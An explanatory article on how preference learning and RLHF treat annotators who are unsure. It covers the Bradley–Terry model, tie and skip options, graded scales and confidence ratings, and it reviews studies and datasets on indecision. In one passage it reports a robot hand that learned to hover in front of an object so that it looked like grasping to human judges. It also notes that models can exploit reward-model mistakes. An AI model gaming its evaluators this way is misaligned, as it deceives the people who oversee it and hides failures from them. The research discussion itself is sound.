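# Learning from Unsure Annotators in Preference Learning

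## How preference learning treats an unsure annotator

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that software cannot check, such as whether one explanation is clearer than another. The people who judge the outputs, called annotators, are often unsure. The usual method makes them choose anyway and treats the resulting inconsistency as random noise. Other methods use the uncertainty in training, as information about either the outputs or the annotator.

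Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows two short poems that two chatbots wrote about an optimistic goldfish. In one, the fish keeps finding wonders as it circles a small bowl. In the other, it hopes for fresh flakes or a castle. An annotator might read both twice and be unable to say which is better. If the screen offers only two buttons, one for each poem, the comparison is a forced choice. The annotator clicks on the first poem, perhaps because it rhymes more neatly. The dataset now holds the prompt, a "chosen" poem and a "rejected" poem, just as it would if the second poem had been gibberish.

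### From a click to a trained model

That entry is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three connected processes: collecting feedback on a model's outputs, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the AI system to score well on the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

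The scores replace annotators' judgements during reinforcement learning, which needs far more judgements than people could supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the method by training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Comparisons were suitable because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) adds that, for language models, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

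Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. An annotator ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a comparison, so one person's ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The last stage trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is there because a language model optimised hard against a reward model can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

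### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between clicks and scores is a formula from 1952. Let d be the utility gap, meaning the value of output A minus the value of output B. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The probability P of choosing A is one half when d = 0 and approaches 1 as d increases. Solving for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log odds of choosing A. Because P depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore determine differences in reward but not its absolute level.

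To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison in which the annotator chose A, it is

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−d̂))],

where d̂ is the reward model's current estimate of the gap. Training averages this over the dataset and lowers it by raising d̂. The strength of the push from one click is 1 minus the probability that the reward model already gave to that choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rewrote the same formula and loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so their method learns from the clicks with no separate reward model.

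The formula gives a 0.60 probability of choosing the better answer in a near-tie with a gap of 0.4, and 0.88 in a clear case with a gap of 2. If one annotator judges each pair and picks the better answer both times, and the reward model starts out scoring all four answers equally, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, for both pairs, and each click pushes d̂ upwards with strength 0.5. Four times in ten, the near-tie click will go to the worse answer and push d̂ just as strongly in the wrong direction.

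Preference data does not record an annotator's hesitation separately. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) formalize this point by modeling a person as holding several priorities at once. They show that Bradley–Terry and related models are the special case where all the evidence reduces to one score difference. In that case, indecision can appear only as random variation between decisive answers.

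### What repeated clicks would recover

A reasonable defence of the standard method is that noise averages out. If many annotators answer the same comparison, the average loss is lowest where the reward model's probability equals the share of annotators who chose A. Out of a hundred clicks on the near-tie, around 60 would be for A, which gives log-odds of ln(60/40) = 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.2. For the clear case, around 88 would be for A, which gives 1.99, with a standard error of about 0.3, so a hundred clicks on each pair are easily enough to tell the two apart.

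Four clicks distinguish a clear case from a near-tie much less reliably. All four go to the better answer 60% of the time in the clear case and 13% of the time in the near-tie, so a unanimous vote is only weak evidence that the case is clear. Taken alone, a unanimous vote would also make the estimated gap infinite. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that taking the most common label from three annotators modestly raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%.

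Most comparisons get one label or a handful. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, needed at least two labels per comparison, so they discarded most of the Reddit TL;DR summarisation data, where the typical pair had one annotator, and kept 3,217 pairs. MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers, has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, a similar one, has three to five. In PRISM, another widely used dataset, each conversation has one participant, so no two annotators judge the same item. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ran into this when looking for data on annotator disagreement, and describes datasets that keep several people's separate labels as scarce.

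Averaging can also happen across different questions. A reward model learns features that many answers share, so a thousand single clicks on similar pairs can provide some of the benefit of a thousand clicks on one pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests this in simulation. The researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, once each, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. (A gap of about 0.7 on every pair would produce that rate.) The scaling trend they had found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that noisy labels just need more samples. But this is the most favorable setting possible, because the simulated annotators erred exactly as the training method assumes.

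In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on real labels from MultiPref and tested them on held-out pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.66 on these pairs, compared with 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.58 and 0.67. The measure cannot fall below 0.5 because it is always the probability of the answer the model prefers, and estimation error accounts for some of the excess. Even so, 0.66 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7 between answers that most annotators considered tied.

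### Three kinds of uncertainty

It is easy to lump the annotator's unsureness together with two other things that also go by the name of uncertainty.

An annotator is unsure about a particular pair of outputs at a particular moment, whereas the learner's uncertainty is about the reward and comes from having limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate the learner's uncertainty, covers reward models that produce a range for each score instead of a single number. Suppose two such models both give the goldfish poems a probability of 0.5. One puts the gap in reward between −0.1 and 0.1, so the probability lies between 0.48 and 0.52, and the near-tie is well established. The other puts the gap between −3 and 3, so the probability could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives almost no information about which poem is better. More labels would narrow the wide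 range, but they would not make the annotator any surer. It is also common for a reward model to produce a wide range because the topic is new to it, even though any annotator would spot the better answer at once.

Annotators can disagree even when each of them is quite certain. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. When they examined samples of these pairs by hand, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a long one may both choose without hesitation. Jha isolated 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Luck could explain some of this, because two people guessing between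 two answers will match half the time.

We can't tell from a single agreement rate which of these is happening. Stiennon and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. If every pair of summaries had a gap of 1.6, each annotator would pick the better one 83% of the time, and two annotators would agree on 72% of pairs. They would agree just as often if 44% of the pairs were obvious and the other 56% were coin tosses. Agreement in the study ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. So the pairs and the annotators were not all alike, but skill and difficulty both change between those two figures, so we can't separate their effects.

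Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, distinguish an annotator's confidence from both reliability, since a confident person can be wrong or inconsistent, and disagreement. Very little data can be used to separate the three. Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset that recorded them all, so they built synthetic ones to study them together.

### Close options, or an annotator who cannot tell

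An annotator may be unsure because the two outputs are about equally good. The unsureness is then evidence that the reward gap is near zero, and a reward model should learn to score the outputs about equally. But the annotator may also be unsure because the outputs differ greatly in a way the annotator cannot see. In that case, the unsureness is evidence that the label is less reliable and should get less weight, but it doesn't show how large the reward gap is.

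Casper and colleagues describe an experiment of the second kind. Annotators watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object in a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it. Grasping the object was actually much better than hovering in front of it. But if the annotators had called the clips a tie, and the developers had stored the tie as a 50/50 preference, the reward model would have learned that the two behaviours were worth the same.

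Repeating the comparison does not correct the estimate. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 2, and annotators can see the relevant difference half the time and guess otherwise. They choose the better output with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.69, so with unlimited answers the estimated gap would converge to 0.8. If they could never see the difference, the estimate would converge to zero, and the learner would become more certain of that wrong value. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some guessing by assuming that 10% of all answers were random, which caps the probability of any choice at 95%. But the assumed rate is the same for every comparison, so it does not distinguish the ones where people are guessing.

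Throwing unsure answers away is also unsafe. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that decisions close to the boundary between two options are probably the hardest for people to make, but that a learner must observe them to recover the person's preferences exactly. A record of choices can also mislead about whether there is any preference to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but measurable preference, equivalent to a utility gap of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. They object that random utility models, including Bradley–Terry, do not distinguish this from answers with no preference behind them.

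Outside AI, *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of student admissions, draws a similar distinction between indifference, which is information that two options are equal, and incomparability, which is a lack of information. Christiano and colleagues built much the same distinction into their interface. When annotators marked two clips as equally good, the dataset stored half the preference on each, which pushes the estimated gap towards zero. The researchers left out pairs that annotators said they couldn't compare. Later practice has often been cruder. According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and the eight-point scale that annotators used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint.

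## Why annotators are unsure

The buttons that Christiano and colleagues gave their annotators allowed for two reasons to hesitate. At least six turn up in the research.

### Six causes

The simplest cause is that the outputs are nearly equal, as the goldfish poems were. An annotator can also hesitate because both outputs are bad. If two chatbots answer a medical question and both invent a dose, the annotator may not want to endorse even an answer that is clearly better written. Annotators can also hesitate between two very good outputs. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites consumer research in which shoppers held back when they liked no product enough, and other work in which people avoided choosing between two options they valued highly.

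Sometimes annotators are unsure because each output is better in a way that matters. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) describes a 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir in which some physicians recommended starting neither of two medications because they found it difficult to decide between them. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reported several studies in which people put off a decision more often when the conflict was greater. However, 40 later replications, with 26,703 participants in all, cast doubt on that effect. Conflict may make a choice feel hard without making people more likely to decline to make it.

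Annotators may also lack the knowledge to judge. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one of the answers gives the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A number theorist would spot the mistake, but most annotators would not. Sometimes the question itself leaves out information that even an expert would need. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Four of them said they needed more information about the patients to make a firm judgement.

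The question can also be unclear. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and another printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear prompts like this played a part in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 22% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. These are all shares of disagreements between annotators, not of unsure annotators. The instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. An annotator who settles on one meaning will answer consistently, which hides the ambiguity.

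Finally, an annotator may have no preference to report, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues interpret one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same exchange of greetings. Having no preference differs from finding two outputs equal, because someone who has compared the goldfish poems and found them equal should give the same answer if asked again.

### What a coin flip means

McElfresh and colleagues tested whether people who decline to choose are simply reporting a tie. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Everyone answered the same 15 questions, but 60 people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

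The forced-choice group cast 751 votes (83.4%) for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the other. The group with the coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the other, and chose the coin 275 times (30% of its answers).

The two easy ways to handle those 275 answers in an ordinary preference dataset are to drop them or to count each as half a vote for each patient. Dropping them gives the popular patients 88.7% of the votes. Splitting them gives 77.3%, and would be right if choosing the coin meant a tie. The share under forced choice lies between these figures, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that either treatment is equivalent to forced choice (p < 0.01). Their test treats every answer as independent although each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

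If the two groups were otherwise alike, forced choice would have led people to pick the popular patient in about 195 of the 275 cases where they chose a coin flip (71%, or log odds of 0.9). So on average, people chose the coin flip on pairs where they leaned one way, though less strongly than on the pairs they were willing to decide.

A bigger problem is that forced-choice votes don't reliably show how many people would take the coin. On question 10, 35 of the 62 people took the coin, more than on any other question, yet the forced-choice group voted 54 to 6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes would estimate a utility gap of ln(54/6), or about 2.2, even though most people preferred to toss a coin. On question 4, only 9 people took the coin, but the forced-choice vote was much closer, at 42 to 18.

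McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that would produce a result like question 10's. Two patients are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. The difference is tiny, but everyone can see which patient it favors, so the clicks agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement between clicks implies a large gap. Forced choice can therefore make a near-tie look like a strong preference, which is worse than just hiding unsureness.

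None of this changed a winner in the study because, on each question, the same patient was more popular in both groups. It could change the winner in a closer vote.

### Five models of indecision

To see what else flipping the coin might mean, McElfresh and colleagues wrote five of the possible explanations as formulas. In each, a person scores three responses: choose A, choose B, or flip the coin. The person's judgement adds random noise to each score, and the person gives the response with the highest total. McElfresh and colleagues assumed a type of noise for which the probability of a response is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three responses.

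In the table, u(A) and u(B) are the values of the two options, and λ is a threshold that differs from person to person. The score for choosing B is the score for choosing A with the letters swapped.

| Model | The person flips the coin when | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the gap is small | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Max-δ | the gap is large | u(A) − u(B) | 2\|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ |
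| Min-U | both options are bad | u(A) | λ |
| Max-U | both options are good | u(A) | 2 min{u(A), u(B)} − λ |
| Dom | neither option is better on every feature | smallest value of uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) over the features n | λ |

Min-δ captures the usual idea of a tie, in which a smaller gap makes the coin more likely. With λ = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the probabilities are 56% for the coin, 31% for A and 14% for B. With a gap of 2, the coin falls to 27% and A rises to 72%. Max-δ reverses this relationship. McElfresh and colleagues admit that it makes little intuitive sense and included it for completeness.

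Under Max-U, the probability of a coin flip depends on how good both options are. With λ = 1 and two options worth 2 and 1.8, the probability is 50%. If both options were worth 2 less, the gap would still be 0.2, but the probability would fall to 12%. An unsure response of this kind would therefore contain information about the absolute level of reward, which no number of forced choices could provide. A learner that treated it as a tie would get the gap roughly right in this example but miss the information about the absolute level.

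### Fitting the models to people

For a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues recruited 150 people who could flip the coin and 153 who could not. Each person answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient who had already died, which left 132 in each group. They also excluded 26 people who never used the coin, which left 106 in the group with the coin.

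They fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. A patient's value was a weighted sum of the three features, so fitting an indecision model meant estimating three weights and a threshold. For people who weren't given the option to flip a coin, the models assumed that anyone who would have flipped it either reconsidered until they favoured a patient or picked a patient at random. The comparison also included a standard logit model, random answering and a small neural network.

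The table shows how many people each model fitted best and its median log-likelihood per test answer. Log-likelihood is the log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Median test score | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) | Median test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
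| Max-δ | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random answering | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether these rankings used the training answers or the test answers. Test answers are much more likely, because the neural network fitted the training answers almost perfectly and would have ranked first for nearly everyone if the rankings had used those.

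McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people are indecisive for different reasons, and that only some of them fit the usual assumption that people are unsure when two options seem almost equally good. Twenty training answers are enough to learn roughly what a person values. The fitted weights were similar whichever model the researchers used, and people generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents.

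But 20 answers are much weaker evidence of why a particular person hesitates. Someone who flips the coin as often as people did in the first survey would do so only about six times in 20 answers. The median scores of Max-U and Min-δ also differ by just 0.02 per answer, which over 20 answers favours one model by a factor of only 1.5. With eight models this close, different models would fit different people best even if everyone hesitated for the same reason. The vote counts from the first survey are better evidence that a coin flip isn't always a tie.

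In the forced-choice group, Min-δ and Max-δ both beat the standard logit model. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models describe people's decisions more accurately even when nobody can express indecision. But the better fit may instead come from a difference in scale. Both models give A a score of d and B a score of −d, so the log odds of choosing A over B are 2d, twice what a standard logit model gives for the same values. The search for the best weights only covered the range from −1 to 1, so these two models could represent stronger preferences than the others. Min-U, Max-U and the logit model don't have this doubling, and their median scores are almost identical. Min-δ and Max-δ also fitted equally well, even though they make opposite assumptions about when people hesitate.

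The simple rule, Min-δ, may still work well for a model trained on many annotators' pooled answers. McElfresh and colleagues trained models on answers from 100 people who had the coin option, then predicted the whole group's answers. Min-δ scored −0.87, about the same as more complicated mixtures of models (−0.88) and better than the logit model (−0.94). Only the neural network did better, at −0.77.

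The wording of the option matters too. "Flip a coin" is a way of deciding, and people may think it inappropriate even when they find the two sides equal. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, presented a dilemma over which of two patients should get a kidney. The arguments on each side seemed equally strong to 40 of 76 people, but only 20 of 76 chose the coin when asked to decide what to do. In a similar dilemma about two car-crash victims, 36 of 61 people judged the arguments equal and 10 of 58 chose the coin. When asked what would be fair, 16 of 45 chose it.

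So people who see a tie may refuse to toss a coin. Others may toss the coin despite having a preference, because it seems fairer or they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. The 30% rate in the first survey is therefore a poor estimate of how often people saw the patients as equal. It is an even poorer guide to how often annotators would call two chatbot answers a tie, where much less is at stake.

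### Indifference and conflict

Dom was meant to capture conflict between considerations, but it was the best fit for none of the 106 people who could choose to flip a coin. This may be because its formula scores an option only by the feature on which that option compares worst. If one patient is much younger than the other and has two more dependents but drinks slightly more, neither advantage counts toward that patient's score.

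Flanigan and Si total the evidence for each option separately. Each of a person's priorities adds to the total for the option it favours, in proportion to its importance. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If the sum is above the threshold but the difference between the totals is too small a share of the sum, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person can decide. They illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

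Here is how it works with both thresholds at 0.25, a setting they used in some of their simulations:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Difference as a share of the sum | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 25% | indifferent |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 6% | in conflict |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 67% | prefers A |

The differences for the first two pairs are 0.02 and 0.05, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat them almost alike. But suppose that tomorrow the annotator gives a quarter more weight to everything in B's favour. The indifferent pair hardly changes. The conflicted pair goes from 0.05 in favour of A to 0.05 in favour of B. Both answers are evidence that the gap is small, but under conflict the sign of the gap is much less stable. (Even so, the simulated learner gained almost nothing from having separate buttons for the two states.)

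Annotators can be unsure because they feel conflicted, as in interviews by Keswani and colleagues where participants talked through three choices between kidney patients. In one, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose the first patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another was undecided and went by the years of life. A third felt that the pros and cons cancelled out, went by time on the waiting list, and made the opposite choice from the second participant. A forced-choice dataset would record these last two participants as having opposing preferences, although both were unsure and only used different tie-breakers.

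Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts and coded all 60 comparisons, both by hand and with a language model. They looked for explicit statements of difficulty, changes of mind, extended weighing of both sides, hedging, and discomfort at having to choose. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one of these markers, and 8 showed them on two or more of their three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues had counted only 6 who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence.

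The higher figure depends on a broad definition of hedging, which could include "probably" and "I guess", phrases people often use when they think aloud. The comparisons were also meant to be hard. Keswani and colleagues designed the first so that two features the participant cared about favored different options. They took the other two from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers on a second viewing. The recoding is good evidence that people can put their hesitation into words, but it doesn't show how often they hesitate over ordinary comparisons, or whether they do so from conflict or indifference.

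### From the cause to the data

A data collector can't tell from a click on "can't decide" why the annotator was unsure, and has to find out some other way, such as by asking a follow-up question or checking whether the annotator knows the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend training on genuine preferences, excluding or downweighting answers given without a preference, and repairing the question or screening annotators where the measurement failed. Data collectors can extend this approach to all six causes.

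| Cause | What the unsure answer says about the reward | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are nearly equal | The gap is close to zero | Use it as evidence of a small gap |
| Both are bad, or both are good | Something about the level of both rewards, but little about the gap | Rewrite the question to ask whether each output is acceptable, and don't store the answer as a tie |
| Considerations conflict | The gap is small compared with what is at stake, and its sign may change | Rewrite the question to say which consideration matters most, or ask about each one separately; failing that, use it as weak evidence of a small gap |
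| The annotator lacks knowledge | Almost nothing, and the gap may be large | Ask someone better informed, or add the facts if the question left them out |
| The question is unclear | Little, because the gap may differ between readings | Rewrite the question |
| There is no preference | Nothing | Exclude it |

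## Asking annotators how sure they are

All of these remedies require the dataset builder to know which answers annotators were unsure about, and a forced choice doesn't record that. Asking annotators is the direct way to find out. The table compares the main answer formats.

| Format | What it records | Cost | What it merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which output the annotator picked | The lowest | All six causes, with each other and with firm preferences |
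| Tie option | A pick, or that the outputs seem equal | One more button, and a temptation to avoid close reading | Near-equality, two bad or two good outputs, and some conflict |
| "Can't decide" or skip | A pick, or that the annotator could not judge | One more button, and fewer usable labels | Missing knowledge, unclear questions, conflict and having no preference |
| Graded scale | A pick and a grade such as "slightly better" | More options to weigh, which people use differently | Small differences and doubts about the pick |
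| Separate confidence rating | A pick and how sure the annotator is | A second answer | Every cause of low confidence |
| Numerical probability | A pick and a chance of being right | The slowest, and people need practice | The same causes, plus personal habits with numbers |

### Ties and skips

Offering more answers need not slow annotators down. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues had four answers to choose from and took three to five seconds on the average question. The left and right arrow keys picked a clip, the up key meant "tie" and the down key meant "can't tell". The instructions told contractors to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, they were to answer "tie" if both pendulums had fallen and "can't tell" if a pendulum was off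 the side of the screen.

Those two keys separate near-ties from pairs the annotator can't judge, but they work less well when the annotator's criteria conflict. An annotator who thinks one goldfish poem has better rhymes and the other has better ideas could reasonably press either key.

Some protocols use one button to mean either that both outputs are bad or that the annotator can't judge them. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with science or engineering degrees chose between A, B, "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". Given the two medical answers with invented doses, a pharmacist would press the last button because she knows that both are wrong, while a layperson would press it because he can't tell. Only the pharmacist's choice is evidence that both rewards are low. The annotators in this study also saw a reference answer, which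 probably limited the confusion, but most preference questions have no reference answer.

### Two meanings of "slightly better"

Graded scales are supposed to record preference strength, but annotators can also use them to express confidence. Suppose one annotator compares two answers that differ only by a typo. She is certain that the clean one is better, by a utility gap of 0.4. Another annotator compares two medical answers. He thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A is better by 2 and a 40% chance that it is worse by 2. His expected gap is also 0.4 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2), so both annotators might click "slightly better".

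A reward model should learn from the click on the typo pair that the two options are close in quality. The click on the medical pair is evidence that one option is much better, but it's unclear which, so the dataset builder should show that pair to someone with medical training. Treating both clicks as signs of a small gap is the same mistake as calling the robot-hand clips a tie.

The wording of the grades can make this worse. In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of language models from Meta, annotators had to choose a response and then grade their preference with one of four labels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The bottom grade covers both a small difference and an unsure annotator. The grades still carry information, since Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of held-out helpfulness comparisons at the top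 grade, then 68%, 61% and 55% at the lower grades. For its safety reward model, agreement on safety comparisons fell from 94% at the top grade to 55% at the bottom.

The 55% at the bottom could be because the outputs were nearly equal, the annotators missed a real difference, or the reward model failed to learn something the annotators saw. If annotators picked the better output in 60% of these pairs, even a perfect reward model would match only 60% of their picks.

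A separate confidence rating avoids some of the ambiguity. For *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge generated music, people said which of two pieces followed the instructions better and which sounded better, and rated their confidence in each judgement. They preferred the same piece on both counts in 3,309 of 4,027 votes, and their average confidence was higher in those votes than in the other 718. This suggests people feel less sure when considerations conflict. But the conflict is visible only because people judged the two considerations separately. A single low rating of overall confidence could just as well have come from someone who knew nothing about music.

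### What dataset builders kept

Dataset builders have often recorded how sure annotators were and then left that information out of training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* asked annotators to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred. To choose between reward models, the researchers used a validation set containing only high-confidence labels. They also tried removing low-confidence labels from the training data, but found that it was better to keep them, even though they were less useful than the others.

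Meta did train on its grades, requiring a wider margin between the reward model's scores for two responses when the grade was higher. Its annotators made over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share in the bottom grade rose sharply as the chatbot improved, because they increasingly had to choose between two good answers. For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta changed the bottom grade to "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. This time it trained only on pairs in the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses.

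Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. Annotators gave one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero, or marked neither response as valid. This had some benefit, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same score on a five-point helpfulness scale.

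But the guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they thought the two were otherwise tied. Anyone who found the goldfish poems equal would therefore record a slight preference for the shorter one, and a reward model trained on enough of these labels could learn to value brevity more than the annotators do. Some annotators also skipped tasks they couldn't rate. A skip appears in the data only as a missing label, so nobody can tell from it that the annotator lacked the knowledge to judge.

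Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pairs where those three were more than two points apart. They then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they considered these preferences low-confidence and thought they might add noise. Since the scale has no zero, and −1 and 1 are two points apart, an average can only round to zero if all three grades were "slightly better", the mildest grade available, and the annotators disagreed about which response was better. Such a split is about the best evidence of a near-tie that the format can produce.

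Discarding these pairs makes the dataset look more reliable. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalises large disagreements most, was 0.49 for the raw grades. It rose to 0.84 after the first two steps and to 0.88 after the third. Some of that increase is automatic, because each step removes labels that disagree.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the successor dataset, which has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. They kept the same answer options and again left pairs whose grades averaged zero out of reward-model training, but this time they published those pairs. In training, they gave more weight to pairs with a stronger grade.

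The more recent *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) let annotators choose a tie and discarded even more data. In this study, 87 people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. The five-point scale had "about the same" in the middle. Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only 291 pairs, all with one answer rated "much better".

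They based this decision on a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. Participants preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and less if answers from the same person tend to be alike, so it's weak evidence for throwing away every mild preference.

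For many commercial models, it's unclear what developers do with answers that annotators were unsure about. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training data, could not establish whether some of the filtering steps described for Llama 3 applied to preference data. For Llama 4, it found only a vague statement that Meta used classifiers to select high-quality prompts and responses.

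### Whether stated confidence is calibrated

A learner can take an annotator's stated confidence at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the choices the annotator makes with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can check this only when they know the right answers, so much of the evidence comes from tasks such as labelling images.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people about 28 features of birds in photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape. Participants selected the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show the probability of each. On average, they underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. The researchers suspect that people save effort by considering only a few options and rounding near-certainty up to 100.

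Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, and a few were very poorly calibrated. But the overall results make participants look better calibrated than they were, because they got credit for many easy answers of 0%, such as ruling out purple feathers. The researchers also took the correct answers from older labels averaged over all birds of the same species, so someone who honestly answered 50% because the tail was out of sight could look badly calibrated.

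Rounding up does the most harm when the learner uses the stated confidence as an exact probability. A probability of 90% corresponds to log odds of 2.2, and 99% to 4.6, but 100% corresponds to infinite log odds. A learner would have to cap such answers or correct them using the annotator's past accuracy.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. An earlier version of the bird dataset let annotators say they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. Collins and colleagues tested image-recognition models that let people correct the features they detect. How much the corrections helped sometimes changed dramatically with the probability the researchers substituted for "probably".

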